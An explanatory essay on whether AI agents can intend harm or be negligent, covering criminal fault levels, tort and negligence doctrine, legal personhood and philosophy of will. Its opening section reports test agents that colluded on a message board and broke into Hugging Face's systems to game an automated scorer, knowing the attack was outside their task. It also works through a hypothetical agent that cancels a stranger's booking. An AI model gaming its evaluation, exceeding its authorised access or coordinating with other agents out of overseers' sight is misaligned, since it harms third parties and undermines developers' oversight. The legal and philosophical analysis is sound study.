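# Whether machines can have intentions or be negligent

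## What intention and negligence mean in law, and why machines raise a problem

Lawyers distinguish between harm caused on purpose, harm caused by carelessness, and accidents for which nobody is to blame. The distinction can determine whether a crime took place, which civil wrong a person committed, and how heavy the penalty will be. AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software or machinery to carry out a task, now do things that would be crimes or civil wrongs if a person did them. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a system can intend harm or be careless about it, and about whether courts need to answer that question.

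In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work in isolation on a set of hacking problems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had contacted one another on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of these then took part in the attack. The investigators worked from OpenAI's records on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. Many of the agents had problems that, by an oversight, had no solution, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Agents joined in even though they recognised in their written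 reasoning that the attack was outside their task. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI did not know about the breach for about a week. The company describes the behaviour as unintended.

On 30 September Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified about the incident before Senator Josh Hawley's subcommittee of the US Senate. Ohm proposed replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout any of the long reports on it. He said the resulting document "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

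The substitution changes the actor but nothing that happened on the computers. A prosecutor can charge an employee, and an employee has a mind, so a jury can find that the employee intended to get in. A machine might have intentions and still be beyond the reach of a criminal court, while a company can stand trial without having a mind in the way its staff do. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm told senators the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws in cases involving AI agents, because legislators wrote that standard for human perpetrators. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Ohm recommended Congress consider strict liability, which is liability without proof of intention or negligence, where AI agents injure or kill people or damage critical infrastructure.

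### The four levels of fault in criminal law

Most crimes combine some conduct with a state of mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". Older American statutes described the state of mind with words such as "maliciously" or "wickedly", which had no settled meaning. In 1962 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and scholars, published the Model Penal Code, a draft criminal code that replaced these words with four defined terms. The Code is not itself law, and Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* describes its culpability section as directed mainly at legislatures, which can rewrite their own statutes to match. Many did so. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, reviews the law of twenty-five states whose fault provisions show the Code's influence. The vocabulary varies a little from state to state. The Pennsylvania General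 Assembly's *General requirements of culpability* uses "intentionally" where the Code uses "purposely".

For a harmful result, the four levels run as follows, from the most blameworthy to the least.

| Level | What the prosecutor must prove |
|---|---|
| Purposely | Causing the result was the actor's "conscious object". |
| Knowingly | The actor was aware that the result was practically certain to follow. |
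| Recklessly | The actor consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result, and this was a gross departure from the conduct of a law-abiding person. |
| Negligently | The actor should have been aware of such a risk, and failing to notice it was a gross departure from the care of a reasonable person. |

Proof of a higher level satisfies a requirement for a lower one. Where a statute names no level, the Code's default minimum is recklessness, so a careless person commits no crime unless the legislature has said otherwise. The prosecution must also prove fault for each material element of the offence separately. A burglar, for example, must enter a building deliberately and know that the entry is without permission. Someone who walks into the wrong hotel room by mistake enters deliberately but doesn't know that they lack permission. The main US hacking statute similarly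 requires proof that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

Three of the four levels depend on the actor's mental state, and the drafters clearly had humans in mind. For example, the Code's text, as reprinted in Open Casebook's *Appendix*, describes purpose as a "conscious object". If "conscious" means that the actor must have experiences, a system without experiences cannot act with purpose. But the drafters may only have wanted to distinguish an aim the actor really had from one an observer reads into the conduct, in which case the word settles much less. The conduct half of a crime raises a similar difficulty. The Code requires a voluntary act, and its list of movements that do not qualify, in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*, ends with any bodily movement that is not a product of "the effort or determination of the actor". An AI agent that sends commands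 over a network makes no bodily movements.

### Direct and oblique intent

A person directly intends the results that he or she aims at, whether for their own sake or as a means to something else. Lawyers use the term "oblique intent" for side effects that the person does not want but foresees as virtually certain. In the standard classroom example, a man puts a bomb on a cargo plane to claim the insurance. The payout is his end and the destruction of the cargo is his means. The crew's deaths are neither, because his plan would still work if they all parachuted to safety. But he knows that they will almost certainly die, so he obliquely intends their deaths.

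Legal systems classify such cases differently. In England, since the House of Lords decided *R v Woollin* (1998), a jury may find that a murder defendant intended death or serious injury if it was virtually certain and the defendant realized this. Under the Model Penal Code, the bomber kills the crew knowingly, which is one level below purposely, but either level is enough for murder. In both systems, a person who foresees a result as much less than certain does not intend it merely by foreseeing it. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend and sees the danger is reckless.

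Tort, the civil law under which people sue for harm, draws the line in nearly the same place. The standard American summary, the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, treats a consequence as intended if the actor desires it or "believes that the consequences are substantially certain to result", as quoted in Harvard University's *Intentional Harm*. Law students learn this "substantial certainty" test from *Garratt v. Dailey*, which the Supreme Court of Washington decided in 1955. Brian Dailey, aged five, moved a garden chair just as Ruth Garratt was about to sit on it, and she fell and broke her hip. The trial judge found that he had not meant to hurt her or even to play a prank. The Supreme Court's opinion, excerpted in Western New England University's *Garratt v. Dailey Torts Mock Law Class Excerpted*, adopts the rule that knowledge is enough if the actor knows the contact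 is substantially certain. The court sent the case back for a finding on whether the boy had known that she would try to sit where the chair had been, and the trial judge found that he had.

Tort law does not require malice, maturity or sound judgment for intention in this sense. A five-year-old can have it, and so can someone who is mentally ill or who acts in good faith on a mistake. *Student Doctrinal Outline at End of Battery* (2021), a teaching outline from the Association of American Law Schools (AALS), gives the examples of an insane woman who struck her caregiver and a hunter who shot a dog, believing it was a wolf. These cases give less support than they seem to for the view that machines can have intentions, because in each one the defendant was human and the court could assume that the defendant had beliefs about the situation.

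### Motive, and the difference between subjective and objective tests

Motive is why a person has a given aim, and for most purposes it does not affect whether the person intended the result. A son who gives his dying father a fatal dose out of pity intends the death just as much as one who does it for the inheritance. Motive may still help prove the case or lead a judge to pass a lighter sentence. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI (2026) first stated that its models had gone after the test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues later concluded that most of the effort went into understanding the scorer. If the intruders had been people, this would have been a dispute about motive, and on either account they would have meant to get in.

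The test for intention is ordinarily subjective, meaning that it depends on what this particular actor aimed at or foresaw. Judges and juries cannot observe that directly, so they infer it from what the person did and said, and from what anyone in that position would have known. An objective test compares the actor's conduct with an outside standard, and the actor's own thoughts do not decide the outcome. Recklessness under the Model Penal Code combines the two tests, because the actor must have noticed the risk, but the seriousness of ignoring it depends on how a law-abiding person would have behaved.

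In contract law, "intention" does not always refer to something inside a person. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced an offer that the seller said was a joke, because the buyer could reasonably take it seriously. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, quotes the court's instruction to look to a person's "outward expression" and not to a "secret and unexpressed intention". Rane considers this kind of test the practical one for AI systems, because intent is hard to define in terms of a model's internal numbers. However, the rule exists to protect people who rely on what others appear to promise. Criminal courts have stronger reasons to care whether a person really had the intention they appeared to have, because those courts punish people.

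### The elements of negligence

Negligence is the main objective test in the law of harm. A claimant has to establish four things. First, the defendant owed the claimant a duty to take care. Second, the defendant breached that duty by behaving less carefully than a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. Third, the breach caused the harm, which usually means that the harm would not have happened without the breach and was of a foreseeable kind. Fourth, the claimant suffered actual damage of a kind that courts compensate, so a near miss gives no claim, however careless the defendant was.

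Negligence is judged against what a reasonable person would have done, so a defendant who sincerely did his best can still be negligent. Rane illustrates this with the 1837 English case *Vaughan v. Menlove*. Menlove built a haystack near the boundary of his land, and when his neighbour repeatedly warned him that it might catch fire, he said he would chance it. The haystack caught fire and the neighbour's cottages burned. Menlove's lawyers argued that he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, however poor that might be, but the court refused to let the standard of care vary with each person's judgment. Rane also distinguishes the reasonable person from the average person, who may occasionally text while driving when a reasonable person would not.

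Criminal negligence is narrower than negligence in tort, because the Model Penal Code requires a gross departure from reasonable care, while civil courts require only an ordinary one. Neither the prosecutor nor the claimant has to show that the defendant noticed the danger. That makes negligence seem easier to apply to machines than intention, since a court could compare what a system did with what a careful person would have done, without examining its inner workings. The obstacle is the prior requirement that the defendant owe a duty of care.

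### Why an AI system cannot be a defendant

Legal systems distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which do not. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that AI systems are objects in every jurisdiction that has ruled on the question. An AI system is therefore not a legal person, and nobody can currently prosecute or sue one. The law can make non-humans legal persons. It has done so for companies, which can be prosecuted and sued, to organise rights and liabilities among the people connected with them, but it has not done so for AI systems.

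Courts sometimes hear a case that seems to be against a thing. Alexander and colleagues mention *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, from 1828. Such proceedings settle who is entitled to goods when the owner is absent or unknown, and they don't treat the goods as wrongdoers. When an object causes harm, courts look for a person who is responsible. The maker of a faulty car may be liable for the defect, and the owner of an animal may be liable even without fault. If no person is responsible, the event counts as an act of God and the victim bears the loss. The first lawsuits over AI agents follow the same pattern. Liu reports that an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued over the Hugging Face break-in on 29 September 2026. The defendant is OpenAI, which calls the suit meritless, and the agents appear only as things that OpenAI should keep out of other people's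 computers.

What goes on inside the machine may still matter in law. If a human employee had carried out the break-in, the employee's intention would have counted, and in many circumstances the employer would have been liable. If the agent is only a tool, the only intentions that count are those of the people at OpenAI, and no evidence has emerged that any of them wanted Hugging Face attacked. How the law classifies the agent can therefore determine whether anybody had the state of mind that a statute requires. Alexander and colleagues argue that the division into subjects and objects works best when objects are predictable and under someone's control, and agents of the kind OpenAI was testing were neither.

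### The scheduling agent

The levels of fault are easier to tell apart in a small invented example than in a break-in by hundreds of agents. A user tells a scheduling agent to get an appointment for tomorrow, but tomorrow is full. The user ends up with an appointment, and a stranger loses theirs.

In version one, the agent finds the stranger's booking, cancels it to free the slot, and puts the user in. A human assistant who did this would have directly intended the cancellation, because it was the means to the end of getting the user an appointment. The assistant's wish to help and lack of ill will toward the stranger would not change this, because they concern motive. The stranger's loss would also count as intended under the idea of substantial certainty, even if the assistant wanted only an empty slot, because anyone who knowingly cancels a person's booking is sure that the person will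 lose it.

In version two, the agent frees the slot in the same way, but the question is now about the stranger's distress on finding out. The distress is foreseeable, but the plan would succeed just as well without it. For the human assistant, the answer depends on what he or she foresaw. An assistant who was practically certain that the stranger would be upset caused the distress knowingly, and so with oblique intent. One who saw only a risk of it, and had no good reason to run that risk, was reckless, and one who never thought about it was negligent at most. It is much less clear what would count as foresight in an agent. A language model can accurately describe how people feel when a clinic cancels on them, but that doesn't show that this knowledge played any part when the agent cancelled the booking.

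In version three, the agent overwrites the stranger's booking because it did not check whether the slot was taken. Nobody planned or foresaw the loss. A human assistant who did this would have fallen below the standard of reasonable care and would clearly have caused the loss. The stranger's claim might still fail for lack of damage, because courts seldom compensate mere disappointment in negligence, but it would be much stronger if the appointment was with a doctor and the delay made an illness worse. If an agent takes the assistant's place, the stranger does not need to prove a state of mind, but someone must have owed the stranger a duty, and an object owes none. The negligent party might be the developer, for building an agent that writes to a calendar without reading it first, or it might be the business that deployed the agent, or the user. It is also possible that nobody was negligent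 and the agent was a defective product.

Writers on the subject have taken four main positions on cases like these. The first is that machines pursue goals but have no will, meaning they cannot choose or reject their own ends, and so can neither intend the cancellation nor be careless about it. The second is that an intention is whatever state guides plans and actions, so the agent in version one may intend the cancellation much as the assistant does. The third is that the law may treat the agent as having intended the result where there is good legal reason to do so, whatever the machine is really like. The fourth is that courts should judge only the people who make, deploy and use the machine. Hawley took this position at the Senate hearing, where he called AI agents "a product", according to Roll Call.

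## The case that machines have goals but no will

Defenders of the first position accept that AI agents pursue goals but deny that pursuing a goal amounts to the kind of intention that makes someone responsible for a harm. A torpedo can change course whenever its target does, yet nobody blames it for sinking the ship. On this view, the people who fired the torpedo have what philosophers traditionally call a will, and the torpedo does not. It is hard, however, to define a will without excluding people whom courts rightly hold responsible.

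### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wanted to make purpose a respectable scientific concept. They ignored what an object is made of and looked only at how it and its surroundings affect each other. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object has a definite relation to some other object or event. Many machines fail this test. A clock, for example, serves its owner's purpose but does not move towards any particular end state. The paper classes machines such as target-seeking torpedoes as "intrinsically purposeful" because they do move towards one.

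The torpedo works by negative feedback. It detects how far it is off target, steers to reduce the error, and measures again. Rosenblueth and his co-authors thought that human movement depends on the same principle, and pointed to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings in ever larger arcs until the water spills, much as a badly tuned machine overshoots, overcorrects and misses its target.

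The same paper bases the idea of purpose on voluntary action. A person who decides to drink selects a purpose, and the muscles then carry it out automatically. Feedback explains how a purpose is carried out but not how it is selected, and somebody else selected the torpedo's purpose.

The philosopher Richard Taylor argued in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that the definition covered far too much. He pointed out that even a motionless object "behaves" on this definition if the things around it move. A clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Day reaches a final condition that matches an event, so it would seem to have had that moment as its goal. To exclude such cases, an observer has to decide which end state is the real goal, and Taylor suspected that observers do this by assuming human purposes without saying so. The clock is a weaker objection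 to calling feedback-controlled behaviour purposeful, because no error signal steers it towards midnight. But a thermostat does correct its errors, and few people think it intends to warm the room.

Rosenblueth and Wiener, replying to Taylor in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, accepted that a compass needle could count as purposeful. They insisted that observers must be able to recognise purpose from the act, without speculating about the nature of whatever performs it. *The Things We Do* quotes their example of a car that chases a man to run him down. They asked what difference it makes to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a person or a machine is driving. Who is driving doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict where the car will go, but it would matter a great deal to a prosecutor, as with Ohm's substitution of an employee for an AI agent.

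Taylor himself proposed that behaviour is purposeful only if the actor desires some future state and believes the behaviour will bring it about, though the actor need not be aware of either the desire or the belief. This seems to exclude the thermostat, but it does not exclude a dog digging for a bone. Because dogs are not responsible for what they do, philosophers who write about responsibility have looked for something more than desire and belief.

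### What a will might add

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that an action is a movement that the agent guides. When a person's pupils shrink in bright light, the movement serves a purpose and adjusts to circumstances, but a mechanism inside the person guides it, not the person. A driver who coasts downhill guides the car even while doing nothing, because he is ready to brake or steer. An AI agent would likewise have to monitor what it is doing and be able to stop, and this control would have to belong to the system as a whole, not to an isolated part. The scheduling agent might qualify if it checks each step before taking it. Frankfurt's condition is easy to meet, since he held that even a spider guides its legs when it walks, though not when a boy moves them with strings.

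Frankfurt's earlier paper, from 1971, sets a stricter standard, based on people's attitudes to their own desires. One drug addict craves the drug but does not want to act on the craving, another is glad to have it, and a third does not care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt called the third kind a "wanton", and he counted animals and very young children as wantons. A wanton may still reason very well about how to get what it wants, which is roughly how defenders of the first position picture an AI agent. To be more than a wanton, a system would have to represent its own aims and prefer to act on some of them, and that preference would have to affect what it does. A model that writes "I want to be helpful" has not shown this, because training could produce the sentence without producing anything that controls the model's behavior.

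Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about desires is just another desire, so it is unclear why it should have any special authority. For example, if an engineer gave the torpedo a second controller that chose between two target-seeking routines, few people would say that this gave the torpedo a will.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998) look instead at how the process behind an action would respond to different reasons. The process must enable the agent to recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a regular, intelligible pattern. In at least one possible situation, it must also lead the agent to act otherwise because there is good reason to. The agent must also have made the process its own, by coming to see itself as the source of its actions and as a fair target for praise and blame.

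An experimenter could test part of this by telling the scheduling agent that the stranger's appointment is for urgent surgery and seeing whether it leaves the booking alone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised a reason not to and attacked anyway, but this does not prove that they were incapable of acting on that reason. A typical guilty defendant also knows that an act is wrong and does it anyway. Ownership is harder to test, because a model can produce text that accepts responsibility whether or not it has any view of itself.

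P. F. Strawson started in 1962 from resentment, gratitude and indignation, which are responses to the good or ill will that people show each other. Someone who steps on another person's hand by accident has an excuse, but is still the sort of person others could resent. With a small child, or an adult with a severe mental disorder, people tend to give up resentment and think about how to manage, treat or train them. Watson later described blame as a demand that makes sense only if the person it is addressed to can understand it. For blame to make sense, an AI system would therefore have to understand a complaint as a demand for better treatment, and change its conduct because it accepted the demand. AI companies do respond to complaints by retraining or restricting their models, but this is closer to what Strawson called managing.

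### Whether a will requires feeling

None of these conditions explicitly mentions pleasure or pain, but Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that the important ones depend on both. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a human and behaves like one but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity or betray its friends without feeling empathy or guilt. Véliz accepts that it could do good and harm, as a hurricane can do harm, but denies that it could be a moral agent. She argues that the same is true of algorithms.

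Véliz argues that a being that feels nothing cannot value anything, and that without valuing something it cannot act for moral reasons. If a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping, Véliz thinks the person's aching arms are not a reason for the robot, because it has no idea what aching arms feel like and is following an instruction. To act for moral reasons, a system would need to be sentient, which Véliz defines as being able, at a minimum, to experience pleasure and pain. Véliz concedes that nobody can prove that algorithms lack sentience, but says the same of rocks and puts the burden of proof on those who think algorithms are sentient.

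Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, examines each capacity that moral agency requires and asks whether it depends on conscious experience. A woman can believe that Switzerland is a country, and take her passport to Zurich because of it, without feeling anything in particular. The same is true of wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard. Even much of the concept of pain does not depend on having felt pain. A being that had never been in pain could know that people in pain want it to stop, that it changes how they act, and that causing it is bad.

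Semler thinks this is enough for acting on moral reasons. A man choosing between a quick route home that would injure a bystander and a slower, harmless one has to notice the bystander, count the injury against the quick route, and choose accordingly. Feelings often help people do this but can also mislead them, and Semler finds no step that requires feelings. The argument is about what a machine could be, and Semler does not claim that existing AI systems qualify.

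Semler's case is more convincing for intention than for caring. Wanting a marker may involve no feeling, but the person who wants it can feel, and she presumably wants it for the sake of something that matters to her. Semler allows that a feeling of fulfilment may come at the end of such a chain of desires, but doubts that it is part of the desires. If that is right, a system without feelings could still intend to cancel a booking, and the dispute with Véliz would be about whether it could be blamed for doing so.

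American law doesn't settle the matter. Coddington and Aryana (2024), in *Blurring the Line Between Human and Machine Minds*, write that it assumes people have consciousness and free will, and that these underpin mens rea. But prosecutors don't ordinarily have to prove that a defendant is capable of experience, because every human defendant is. Companies are the only established non-human defendants, and Coddington and Aryana note that the law deals with them by attributing human states of mind to them.

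### Original and derived intentionality

John Searle's doubt about machines concerns meaning. Philosophers use "intentionality" for the property of being about something, which belongs to beliefs and sentences as well as intentions. A shopping list is about milk only because people use the marks on it to mean milk, so its intentionality is derived. The shopper's thought about milk doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, so its intentionality is original, or "intrinsic" in Searle's term.

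In his best-known argument, from 1980, Searle described a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a room following English rules for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside think the answers come from a Chinese speaker, but the man understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program can never by itself produce understanding. If he is right, the scheduling agent has no intentions of its own, and its plan to cancel the booking is a plan only to the people who interpret it as one.

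Searle's condition requires a system to have states that are about the world without anyone having to interpret them. He thought brains have such states because of their physical causal powers, and he allowed that an artificial machine with the same powers could have them too. Some critics reply that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rules and symbols understands Chinese. Others think cameras and limbs would connect a program's symbols to real things. An AI agent already has such connections, because the stranger loses the appointment even if no human reads the plan. Daniel Dennett rejects Searle's distinction because he thinks a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as having them.

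### The voluntary act

Criminal law seems to require a will, because a defendant must have performed a voluntary act or failed to perform an act that the law required. The Model Penal Code does not count reflexes, convulsions, movements during sleep or unconsciousness, or conduct under hypnosis as voluntary acts. Nineteenth-century jurists such as John Austin defined an act as a bodily movement that follows a volition.

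Two American cases show how the voluntary act requirement works. In *Martin v. State* (1944), police officers in Alabama took a drunk man from his home to a public road and charged him with being drunk in public. The appeal court reversed his conviction because he had not gone there voluntarily. In *People v. Decina* (1956), a driver in New York had an epileptic seizure at the wheel, and his car killed four children. He did not control his movements during the seizure, but the court let the charge stand because he had chosen to drive knowing he was prone to seizures. If an AI agent is incapable of voluntary acts, a court could similarly look for an earlier choice by a person who knew what the agent might do.

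A legislature could extend the Code's definition of an act, which refers to bodily movements, to include sending commands. A court would then have to separate conduct that the agent controls from conduct that it doesn't, which seems possible for software. An agent that cancels a booking because its plan calls for it differs from one that does so because a file is corrupted or an intruder has taken over its account. But the requirement that an act be voluntary has little to do with the richer ideas of a will, because people can act voluntarily without choosing or endorsing their ends.

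### The argument from a fixed objective

The most direct argument for the first position begins with the origin of a machine's goals. It does not depend on any claim about feelings, meaning or bodies.

1. Developers and users set an AI system's final objective, through training and instructions.
2. The system can revise its plans and intermediate goals, but it cannot assess the final objective and give it up.
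3. A system that cannot revise its ends does not choose them.
4. Whoever does not choose their ends is not answerable for them.
5. The system is therefore not answerable for its objective, or for harm that it does in pursuing it.

Véliz supports the second step with the example of software that finds customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by looking for poor people who click on advertisements for payday loans. The software cannot wonder whether this is wrong and switch to more ethical work. To the objection that the software is just not intelligent enough, Véliz answers that a chess program with a moral objection to chess could at least switch itself off in protest. Greater intelligence would not necessarily help, because almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal.

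Véliz's claim that people can only program an algorithm, and cannot persuade it with good reasons, has dated. Users of current language models regularly change what a model does by typing an objection in the middle of a task. This does not settle whether the system's objective has changed, or whether such a system has a single fixed objective at all.

The fifth step also doesn't follow as it stands, because legal responsibility depends mostly on the means used to reach a goal. An employee told to get the boss an appointment did not choose that goal, but would be responsible for cancelling a stranger's booking to achieve it. The usual explanation is that the employee could have refused. The argument therefore also has to claim that a machine cannot refuse, but AI companies train their models to refuse certain requests. Defenders can reply that developers instilled those refusals, though parents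 and teachers instill a good deal in people too.

### People do not choose their deepest ends either

Nobody chooses to want food or company, and people judge new values by the ones they already have. If people had to choose all their ends from the beginning to be answerable, nobody would be answerable for anything. The fourth step therefore needs a weaker reading, on which people are answerable because they can examine their ends and sometimes give them up, wherever those ends came from. On that reading, whether a machine is answerable depends on whether it can revise its objective, even if developers supplied it.

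Derk Pereboom's manipulation cases (2001) make even the weaker reading hard to defend. In each of them a man called Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. He endorses his desire to kill her, his thinking responds to reasons, and nobody forces him, so he seems to meet the conditions that Frankfurt and Fischer and Ravizza set. The cases differ in how he came to reason so selfishly:

- Neuroscientists directly control his reasoning from moment to moment.
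- Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly.
- His family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
- He is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything that happens.

Pereboom expects readers to excuse Plum when neuroscientists control him directly. He finds no difference between neighbouring cases that would justify excusing Plum in one and blaming him in the next, so he concludes that Plum does not deserve blame even when he is an ordinary man.

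The programmed Plum is the most relevant case here because training an AI model resembles what the neuroscientists did to him. Someone who follows Pereboom can excuse the machine, but must also say that human offenders don't deserve blame if earlier causes determine what they do. Pereboom accepts this, and would still detain dangerous people to protect others. Michael McKenna argues in the opposite direction, starting from the thought that the ordinary man may well be responsible. If the cases really are alike, the manipulated Plum may be responsible too, and in that case a machine's programmed origin doesn't excuse it.

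A defender of the first position who wants to excuse machines and still blame people has to find a relevant difference between the programmed Plum and the ordinary one. The most likely one is that other people deliberately gave the programmed Plum his goals. That would excuse a machine whose makers chose its goals, but it fits less well when training gives a system goals that nobody planned. It would also seem to excuse an adult whose parents brought him up to steal, and courts do not accept that as a defence.

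### Children, animals and psychopaths

An account of the will also has to work for small children, animals and psychopaths, who all pursue goals but whose responsibility is limited or disputed. The table applies each condition to them and then to machines.

| Condition | Small child | Dog | Psychopath | Machines it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance of one's own movement | Met | Met | Met | Some: those that cannot monitor and correct what they do |
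| Endorsement of one's desires | Mostly not met | Not met | Met | Some: those without effective preferences about their own aims |
| Responsiveness to moral reasons | Partly met | Not met | Disputed | Some: those whose conduct does not vary with moral reasons |
| Fitness to be addressed by blame | Partly met | Not met | Disputed | Some, or all that feel nothing if understanding blame requires feeling |
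| Sentience | Met | Met | Met | All that feel nothing |
| Original intentionality | Met | Met | Met | All that have only a program |
| Voluntary act | Met | Met, apart from the law's focus on humans | Met | All software agents, as the Code is worded |
| Ability to revise one's ends | Partly met | Not met | Met | Some: those with a fixed objective |

No condition rules out every possible machine. Sentience and original intentionality come closest, since on the views of Véliz and Searle today's AI systems lack them however capably they behave. Behavioural tests therefore cannot show whether a system has them. Experimenters can test for guidance and for much of responsiveness to reasons, and developers may be able to build systems that pass.

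Small children are a problem for the view that intention requires a will. The boy in *Garratt v. Dailey* had intention in the sense that tort law requires. It is safer to say that children can intend things without being fully responsible for them. Semler similarly says that toddlers can act but lack moral concepts. If machines are like toddlers in this respect, then they can have intentions, which contradicts part of the first position.

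Psychopaths are a harder case, because they can reason well and describe other people's feelings accurately but feel little remorse or sympathy. An AI agent that correctly predicts a stranger's distress and cancels the booking anyway looks rather like them. Véliz cites psychopaths as evidence that a being can be intelligent without being a moral agent. Yet courts regularly convict them, and the Model Penal Code's insanity defence does not cover an abnormality that shows itself only in repeated criminal or antisocial conduct. Semler suggests that they may be bad moral agents, who understand morality and choose not to follow it. If the courts are right to convict them, a lack of moral feeling does not excuse a machine either. A defender of the first position would then have to argue that a psychopath differs from a machine in having something to lose. He can suffer in prison and want to get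 out, whereas Véliz calls locking up a robot that values nothing "mere staging".

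## The case that intention is a functional state a machine can have

Defenders of the functional view define an intention by what it does, just as a heart can be defined as whatever pumps blood around a body, whether it is made of muscle or of plastic and metal. A woman who intends to catch a train has some state that makes her look up the timetable, leave the house early and run when she is late. If a state plays this kind of role in a machine, then on their view the machine has an intention, even if it feels nothing and did not choose its own goals. It is hard to describe that role precisely enough to distinguish what a system aims at from what it merely causes.

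### Predicting a system from its goals

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. An observer who takes the physical stance works from the thing's material and the laws of physics. One who takes the design stance assumes the thing will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. One who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expects it to act accordingly. A chess player who takes this stance toward a computer opponent can usually narrow a long list of legal moves to about half a dozen likely ones without knowing anything about the program.

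Dennett concluded that a system really has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. Observers choose whether to use this strategy, but its success is an objective fact. Dennett imagined Martians who could use physics to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares. They would still miss something real if they did not see that the broker could have placed the same order in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market.

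On this view the scheduling agent clearly has goals. Anyone who knows that it has to get an appointment for tomorrow, and that tomorrow is full, can predict that it will try to open up a slot. But an observer can predict the stranger's distress just as confidently, so prediction alone does not show which of the two results the agent is trying to bring about.

### Reasons and plans

Elizabeth Anscombe offered a way to tell them apart in *Intention* (1957). She held that people act intentionally when it makes sense to ask them "Why?" and expect a reason in reply. Here, the agent sent the delete command to cancel the three o'clock booking, cancelled the booking to free the slot, and freed the slot to get the user an appointment. The stranger's distress is not part of this chain of reasons. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, explains that such answers run in the opposite order to the agent's own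 reasoning, which starts from the end and works back to the means.

Anscombe also compared a shopper's list with the list a detective makes while following the shopper. The detective corrects his list if it does not match the basket, while the shopper corrects the basket if it does not match his list. A scheduling agent can do both, updating its record of the calendar to match the calendar and changing the calendar to match its plan.

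Anscombe only partly supports the functional view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), she denied that an intention is a mental state that causes the action, and thought that people who act intentionally know what they are doing and why. A language model can answer "Why?" fluently, but it might give a plausible reason that had no part in producing the action.

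In 1963, Donald Davidson treated reasons as causes. Someone acts for a reason if a desire, together with a belief that the action will satisfy it, causes the action. This is close to Taylor's proposal about purpose, and Davidson saw that the desire and belief have to cause the action in the right way. Suppose a man intends to shake as a signal to his accomplice, and the thought makes him so nervous that he shakes. His intention caused the shaking, but he did not shake intentionally. Similarly, a software agent's plan to cancel a booking could overload the calendar system and delete the booking by accident.

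By 1978 Davidson accepted that his account did not cover intentions formed before any action. A critic may intend to review a book that she has not yet opened, when there is no action yet for her desire and belief to have caused. Michael Bratman (1987) made such intentions for the future the centre of his theory. A person can want to go to two parties on the same evening, but she cannot rationally intend to go to both if she knows that she can't. Once she decides on one, she does not reconsider without a good reason, she works out how to get there, and she turns down other plans that clash. Bratman concluded that intentions are plans, usually incomplete ones, that control conduct, persist over time and guide further reasoning about means.

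Suppose the scheduling agent writes "free the three o'clock slot" in its task list. On Bratman's account, the entry works as an intention if the agent then looks up the booking's reference number, avoids promising the slot to anyone else, and tries again when the first command fails. By the same test, the agent does not intend the stranger's distress, because it does not look for ways to upset the stranger and would not try again if the stranger turned out to be relieved.

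Failing to fill Bratman's roles is weaker evidence that a system lacks an intention than filling them is that it has one, because Bratman accepts that people do some things intentionally without planning them, such as suddenly catching a ball.

### Software built on beliefs, desires and intentions

Programmers have used Bratman's theory as a design. In "belief-desire-intention" software, separate components store what the system takes to be true, what it would like to achieve, and which plans it has committed itself to. Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor asked in 2020 whether software of this kind could have the state of mind that a crime requires. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, summarises their answer, which divides mens rea into two elements:

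- The cognitive element is the ability to perceive a situation, understand it and project what will happen next. Lagioia and Sartor think AI systems are fully capable of this.
- The volitional element is the ability to form desires, which may conflict, and to turn them into intentions, which may not. Someone in London who intends to fly to Los Angeles tomorrow cannot also intend to fly to Shenzhen.

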